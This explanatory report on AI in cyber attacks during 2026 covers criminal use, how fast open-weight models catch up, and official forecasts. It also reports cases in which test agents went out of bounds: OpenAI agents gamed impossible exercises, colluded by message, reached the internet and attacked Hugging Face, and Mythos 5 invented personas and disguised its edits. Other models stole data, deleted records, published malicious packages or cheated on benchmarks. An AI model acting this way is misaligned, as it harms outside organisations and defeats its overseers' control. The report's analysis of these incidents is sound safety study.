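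Horne also said the danger did not come from AI inventing new kinds of attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their goals. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of industry research from August, reports that deceptive messages, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remained the main risks, but that some intruders began to spread through a network in under 30 minutes.

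Such findings show that familiar defences still matter. Sceptics also cite them as evidence that little has changed, but a familiar attack can do more damage if it becomes cheaper or faster. An intruder who needs half an hour leaves defenders far less time than one who needs a day.

### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that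 the other steps needed no AI.

This attack counts as AI-enabled if the definition covers any attack in which an AI tool does some of the work. But it is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled. The thieves hijacked the victim's own AI tool, which was useful to them partly because it belonged to the victim. An AI developer's refusal to serve criminals gives little protection when they use a legitimate customer's account.

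Knowing exactly what the tool did would still not settle how much of the loss to attribute to AI. That depends on how likely the theft was to succeed without it:

loss attributable to AI = (chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it) × amount stolen

Suppose the thieves had a 70% chance of success with the tool. If they would have had a 60% chance without it, because months of preparation had given them other ways in, AI accounts for an expected $630 million. If they would have had only a 5% chance, it accounts for about $4.1 billion. Investigators can reconstruct what the thieves did, but the chance that another route would have worked is a matter of judgement. Assigning the whole $6.3 billion to AI, or none of it, requires an extreme assumption about that chance.

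### What a rise in total harm would look like

Criminals can use AI in nearly every attack without raising total harm, if it only replaces older tools and the number of attempts, their success rate and the average loss stay the same. A rise in total harm should show up as an increase in at least one of those three measures.

| Evidence | If AI has raised total harm | If AI has mostly replaced other tools |
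|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, counted by unchanged rules | Rise by more than in earlier years and stay high | Stay within the usual range while reports of AI use multiply |
| Victims of a known gang | More victims with the same number of members | As many victims with fewer members or lower costs |
| Kinds of victim | More small organisations that once weren't worth the effort | Much the same as before |
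| New vulnerabilities | Attackers exploit more of them within weeks | Early exploitation stays level |
| Financial losses | Grow across many victims | Stay level, apart from a few very large thefts |

The steady UK incident rate into April 2026 and the roughly 200 flaws exploited within a month of publication are both consistent with the right-hand column. Anthropic's cases may indicate more victims per attacker, but they don't include how many victims the same people had before they used AI. Yearly losses are an unreliable measure because one crime, such as the Binance theft, can outweigh thousands of smaller ones.

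A rise in incidents would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because other causes also change the count. In March 2026, a strategist at the insurer AXA XL expected more attacks because of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Better detection would also raise the count. A flat count could hide an increase in attacks if defenders, who also have AI, stopped more of them.

Comparing different kinds of attack would better separate AI's effect from those of war and improved detection. If intrusions that AI agents can run rose by 40% while crimes in which AI is little help rose by 10%, the 30-point difference would be a fairer estimate of AI's effect than the 40%, because war or improved detection would tend to raise both. Investigators would need to record AI use the same way for every incident, including those in which they looked for it and found none. Current lists include only cases in which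 somebody found or suspected AI use.

The steady figures from the spring are also evidence about weaker models. None of the cyber attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 account used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Kimi K3, a downloadable model that has completed AISI's simulated company attack, appeared only in July. Incident counts from the winter of 2026–27 will be a better test of what criminals do with stronger models.

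## Test agents that attacked real organisations

In the attacks described so far, a person chose the victims. During 2026, OpenAI, AISI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that AI agents had acted against outside organisations without being asked to. This happened during tests of the agents' ability to carry out cyber attacks, for which testers usually turn off some safeguards.

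### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim in the largest case, was the first to report it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that a system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were and reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

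The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must attack software through one specified vulnerability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were told not to use any other route and that they would fail if they did. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access and meant them to work separately. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and had left out the filters it uses on its public services. It also wasn't running its usual monitoring of the reasoning that models write down before they act.

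An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the specified way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents that got stuck found how to leave each other messages and how to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test would be scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly expected the scoring to check how they had obtained it.

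The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. The agents also used four accounts on other services and later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

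### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks in late July. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
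|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had failed because people were vigilant.

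In some runs, AISI had mistakenly given the agents instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with the correct instructions.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, which its first search had missed. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which a model has to find hidden text. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the text. The models ran without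 the usual filters, though they had been through their normal safety training.

| Model | What it did | Harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it had no way to abandon its task | Unauthorised access; Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
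| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | 15 outside systems installed it; the model entered one security firm's database |
| Internal research model | Attacked unrelated organisations after its assigned target shut down | Entered accounts and downloaded files, then stopped on recognising a real company |

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

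Much less is public about the other two companies' tests, including about what the models had been told and which safeguards were off. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

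In September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model apparently retrieved no information. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such cases, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that Gemini stopped each time it determined that a company was real.

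Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so those cases are not independent evidence of how often testers lose control of their agents. The Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident had other causes.

### A threat without an attacker

Limiting who may use capable models would not have prevented any of these cases, because developers, a government institute and a specialist testing company were running the models, and all of them would pass any reasonable vetting. Withholding the models from the public would not have helped either. Developers test models before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

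Hugging Face became a target because it might hold information about a test, and another company because of its name. A criminal might not have chosen either of them, so organisations can't judge this risk by how much money a criminal could make from them.

Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, but the models' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

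Operators control the precautions that would have helped. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic replayed the run in which its research model had lost its target, this time giving the model permission to end the task if the test was broken. The model stopped within four turns every time.

### The case that the models were misaligned

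A misaligned model acts in ways its developers did not want, even when it is capable of acting as they intended. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm.

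Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The company showed separate copies of the model each piece of information the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly said so about only 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

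Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. But a few pieces of evidence can outweigh even a strong initial doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction justifies starting with a 1% chance that the systems are real, and that each new piece of evidence is three times as likely if they are. After five independent pieces, the chance should have risen to 71%, and this run lasted more than 1,800 actions. The actual pieces were not independent, since a very accurate simulation of the internet would explain all of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

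Other experiments suggest that suspecting its target was real made little difference to what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still exceeded the task's limits in about 45% of them, as before. Only telling it unambiguously that the system was real and on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route. Reminders of the task's limits worked 90% of the time when they came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when they came three turns earlier.

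These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and AI systems did much of the grading. However, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

The Hugging Face attack supports the same interpretation more directly, because those agents had been told which route to use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway. The investigation was short, and OpenAI set its scope. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

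Misalignment explains why the models continued after they had good reason to stop, but not how they were able to do harm in the first place. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### The case that operators failed to contain them

Many security practitioners see these events mainly as failures of containment. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and later drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Willison was surprised that AISI had given its agents unrestricted internet access, but not at all surprised by what followed. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this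 high" and asked for federal containment requirements.

Bruce Schneier read the exact instructions that AISI published and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. On this view, the remedy is better rules and better barriers.

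This reading explains why these events happened in tests with open connections, poor monitoring or impossible tasks. It fits AISI's incident well, because AISI had neither blocked access to outsiders nor told the agents to leave them alone. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because OpenAI had tried to contain its agents and its instructions forbade the kind of shortcut they were looking for. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the Meta and Anthropic cases came from configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability.

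Models in similar conditions also behaved differently, which poor containment can't explain. Gemini reportedly stopped when it found that its targets were real, while Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Some of OpenAI's agents read the same messages as the others but refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

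The two explanations are compatible, because each incident needed both a way out of the test environment and a model that misused that access. TechSpot quotes Anthropic conceding a "failure of operational security" as well as models that are not "perfectly aligned". The practical disagreement is about which safeguard to rely on in future. Companies can improve isolation now, although OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that the company had tested. Better training might protect people when a barrier fails, but Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was.

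### The suspicion of publicity

Some observers suspected the companies were showing off. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Another commentator asked in a title whether the Hugging Face attack was a "very bad marketing stunt".

Commercial interest may well have influenced how the companies described these events. OpenAI's first statement referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. But a wish for publicity does not explain the order of disclosure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Meta confirmed its case after a news site had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). AISI has no model to sell, so it lacks that commercial motive.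 Google knew about its three intrusions in July but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked in September, because it thought that harmless intrusions did not need disclosing. Its silence suggests that the public list of cases may be incomplete.

### How rare the behaviour was

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of this difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. Every AISI run had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted all runs in which a model could conceivably have had it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to security, and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about.

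The number of agents involved is an even worse guide to how often such behaviour starts, because the agents did not act independently. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, so a single agent's discovery could produce hundreds of attackers. In AISI's test, too, later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

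None of these rates applies to ordinary use. Testers instructed the models to attack something, often told them that everything around them was fictional, and let them work for many hours on tasks that were sometimes impossible. The models also lacked protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into OpenAI's infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

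Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The comparison suggests that newer models behave better. The percentages are weak evidence of how the models would behave in real conditions, because Anthropic designed the test to provoke this behaviour, and the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

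Even if agents rarely went out of bounds in ordinary use, incidents could still be regular, because people use agents far more often than testers do. If agents went out of bounds 100,000 times less often than in AISI's test, ten million runs a day would lead to about eight incidents a day. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a measured rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told a model to attack, but there is some evidence against relying on that. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents working on web research tasks had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents and failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool. Willison thinks these were probably the same agents or similar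 ones. If he is right, some of OpenAI's agents tried to break into an outside system while doing research tasks, although they were still in training and not yet available to customers.

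## How quickly openly available models catch up

Developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them, so restricting a capable closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open-weight model matches them. A restriction can therefore delay attackers by roughly the usual lag between closed and open-weight models.

A restriction delays attackers for less time than that if another company sells an equally capable closed model with safeguards they can get round. It may delay them for slightly longer because the largest open-weight models are hard to run in private. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte of memory even when heavily compressed, so most criminals would have to rent servers or use a company that hosts the model.

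### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for two open-weight models that it thought might lead the field, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. Each model had five attempts at each of AISI's 70 short tasks and ten at The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

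GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, so it was four months behind. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

The estimate applies to the best open-weight model, and other open-weight models can be further behind. V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest closed models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

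AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges. Its pairings of open and closed models also stayed the same when it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. When a model gets stuck on a range, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several other sets of tests and likewise placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

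A more serious limitation is that the method only measures how long open-weight developers took in the past to reach a level that closed models had already passed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the British and American institutes published their joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task starts from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and a model scores higher the more control its exploit gains. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program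 on the target.

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for the top American models. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 did not reach the highest level.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
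| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to do so. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is less affected by chance. Opus 4.6 had averaged about 16 with the same token budget, which would put Kimi K3 five months behind.

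The shortfall in exploit-building is much larger, too large to be explained by chance. A model that fails all 41 tasks is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 9%, whereas the closed models succeeded on almost half. Overall, Kimi K3 was three months behind the closed models on one measure and five months behind on another, and had not yet reached their level on a third. The institutes' overall estimate of its cyber ability is also less certain than their estimates for other models, because it is based only on ExploitBench.

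The Decoder suggested that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) might explain the weak exploit scores. If closed models refuse to build exploits for the public, a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to copy. Safeguards on closed models would then also slow down open-weight ones, but nobody has tested this.

The closed models ran with their filters switched off, while Kimi K3 ran with whatever safeguards Moonshot had given it, which did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test therefore compares what the models can do, not what an attacker could get from them. The public can use the closed models only with the filters on. For an attacker who can't get past those filters, a weaker model that accepts every request may be more useful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building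 tasks, which did not mention a malicious purpose.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of the harder challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real products. Irregular attributed the remaining gap mainly to poor reliability over long operations, and less to a lack of basic security knowledge.

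### Measurements since July

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests in October. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, so they seem to be further behind in cyber attack than in other work.

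Anthropic's assessment was more alarming. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced that model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had an interest in defending its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so its comparison of safeguards needs independent confirmation.

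Some open-weight models have also cheated on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks in some of Irregular's tests but broke its instructions in other tests. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If testers miss such cases, they will overestimate the model's abilities and underestimate the lag.

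The latest measurement is less open to this problem, because AISI cut the models off from the internet. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newest model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. AISI concluded that open-weight models had become more capable but the gap had "broadly held".

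The easiest of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine but no human defenders. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models had solved. These counts are too small to show that the models are equally good, but they make a large advantage for Mythos 5 unlikely. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 again ran without safeguards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing.

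| Measured by | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry, combined tests | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
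| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 until the parameters were public |

Headlines that an open-weight model "matches Mythos" are correct, but Mythos was already six months old in December. The NCSC expects that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. If catching up takes four to seven months from 1 December, when AISI announced the Astra results, open-weight models would reach that level between April and July.

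### Converting months into capability

A lag in months does not show how much less an open-weight model can do. One way to estimate this is to compare time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete. If horizons double every d months and open-weight models are L months behind, the closed models' horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the open-weight model can complete tasks that take an expert one hour, the closed model could complete tasks of about two to three hours. With the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months, the factor would have been 2.4 to 4.4.

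The calculation is rough because it assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at the same steady rate, and the closed models of April were well above AISI's trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, a lag of four to seven months would mean a capability gap of a factor of 2.5 to 5, so the gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. The calculation also combines a lag measured partly on cyber ranges with a doubling time measured only on short tasks with a fixed token limit.

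An average factor can also hide an ability that one model has and the other lacks. Kimi K3 never reached the top level of ExploitBench, which a gap measured in months or multiples does not show. Doubling the horizon also does not make an attacker twice as dangerous, because the effect depends on the target. It may make no difference against a company with an unpatched server, but a great deal of difference against one that only a long, complicated attack could defeat.

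### How much Moonshot held back

The lag also depends on what the developers of open-weight models choose to release. Moonshot said it did not want a freely downloadable model to extend what AI could do in cyber attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company tried to prevent this. Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting flaws during training, even though nobody had set out to teach it to attack. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in later training, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

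Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving each model three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
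| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. Even that small effect is uncertain. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. With 21 tasks, the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have solved 19 and 17, and chance could easily produce a difference of two. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between the 7 tasks Kimi K3 solved and the 17 its successor solved.

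The result suggests that a developer who still wants an excellent programmer can't hold back much attack skill by removing the obvious material. Building an exploit takes much of the same understanding of code as fixing a program. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a developer removed such material from the beginning.

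It also leaves open whether someone who downloads the model could restore the lost skill with a little extra training, which matters most for a model that its developer can't withdraw. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they have no access to the version trained with the security material. Moonshot measured only exploit-building, and AISI's December test shows that the released model can still take over a small network. Attackers can also choose the best open-weight model available. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's model was already slightly better at building exploits than the version Moonshot released, so restraint by one company does little to lengthen the lag.

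### What the months are worth

Sceptics of restrictions argue that a short lag makes it nearly pointless to keep closed models from the public, because within half a year attackers can download models with similar abilities and no effective safeguards, and many defenders go without in the meantime. A government can also cut off access to closed models abruptly, as happened in June, and *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends open-weight models partly as insurance against this. On that view, restricting closed models makes honest users more dependent on open-weight models, which are less restricted.

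Many organisations are also too slow to benefit from a delay. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a criminal gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. If a hospital updates its scanner servers once a year, at a random time, the update has a 33% chance of falling within a given four-month period and a 58% chance of falling within a seven-month one. A browser maker that updates its users' machines every few weeks could deliver several rounds of fixes in either period.

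Supporters of restrictions answer that a few months of repair time are worth having for that kind of software. If defenders fix a flaw before attackers get a similar model, the attackers can't use it against updated machines. Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with letting trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws before comparable models were widely available. If developers restrict each new generation of models at first, attackers who rely on open-weight models eventually get every capability but stay several months behind defenders with early access.

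The number of flaws found overstates what this head start achieved, because by November open-source maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of those Anthropic had reported to them. A published fix can also help attackers before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox updates are among the fastest to reach users, and a hospital's old server would be exposed for much longer.

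The length of the lag therefore isn't enough to settle the argument. A four-month lag in which most important systems are patched is more useful than a seven-month lag in which few are. A better measure of a restriction's benefit would be the share of affected machines that had installed the fixes by the day a comparable open-weight model appeared, but nobody has published that figure for Mythos Preview.

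## Official forecasts and numerical risk models

Governments, insurers and AI developers depend on forecasts to prepare for attacks. Intelligence analysts usually express these forecasts in words, but some researchers now estimate annual losses in dollars, using a mathematical model that shows which assumptions produced the figure.

### The NCSC's forecasts and their record

The NCSC published two forecasts before the large advances of 2026. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* appeared in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both combine public sources with classified intelligence, so outsiders can check the predictions but not all of the reasoning.

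Both use a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, which gives each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. A "remote chance" is at most about 5%, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Readers who don't know the scale can easily misread these phrases. A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, and "unlikely" events should still happen about three times in ten.

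| Forecast | NCSC's wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI makes attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years | Almost certain | Serious UK incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, but AI's contribution is unknown |
| 2024: Attackers achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | On Miessler's public list, AI first did attack work in 2025 |
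| 2025: Finding and exploiting flaws becomes the most significant AI development in cyber attack | Highly likely | Tests since April 2026 support it |
| 2025: Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Almost certain | Mixed evidence |
| 2025: Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 | Unlikely | Test agents attacked Hugging Face this way; people still direct most criminal attacks |
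| 2025: Every defender has access to AI by 2027 | Remote chance | Has not happened |

The forecast about finding flaws is the most impressive, partly because the NCSC had changed its view. In 2024 it expected AI to give organised criminals only minimal help in making malware and exploits. Sixteen months later it ranked this kind of work as the most important development to come, and eleven months after that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 2024 judgement may have been right for the period it covered, which ended in January 2026, but it would have badly misled anyone still relying on it in spring 2026.

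VulnCheck's figures are mixed evidence on whether attackers are exploiting new flaws faster. The median time to exploitation fell, but early exploitation held steady. The NCSC had written that this time was already down to days, so it was probably referring to the fastest attackers, and the figures show no clear acceleration among them.

The forecast on automation now looks the least accurate. The NCSC expected that skilled attackers would still have to take part in advanced attacks, but nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also thought that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Acronis's account of a lone operator suggests otherwise. Even so, one fully automated attack does not show that a probability of 25–35% was wrong.

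One wrong forecast would not discredit the NCSC's use of "almost certain". An analyst who makes ten independent judgements, each with a 95% chance of being right, has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. Testing the NCSC's accuracy would require dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes, and many of its forecasts lack them. For example, the NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly make parts of intrusions "more effective and efficient", but did not say by how much or how to measure it.

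### Forecasts of reported losses

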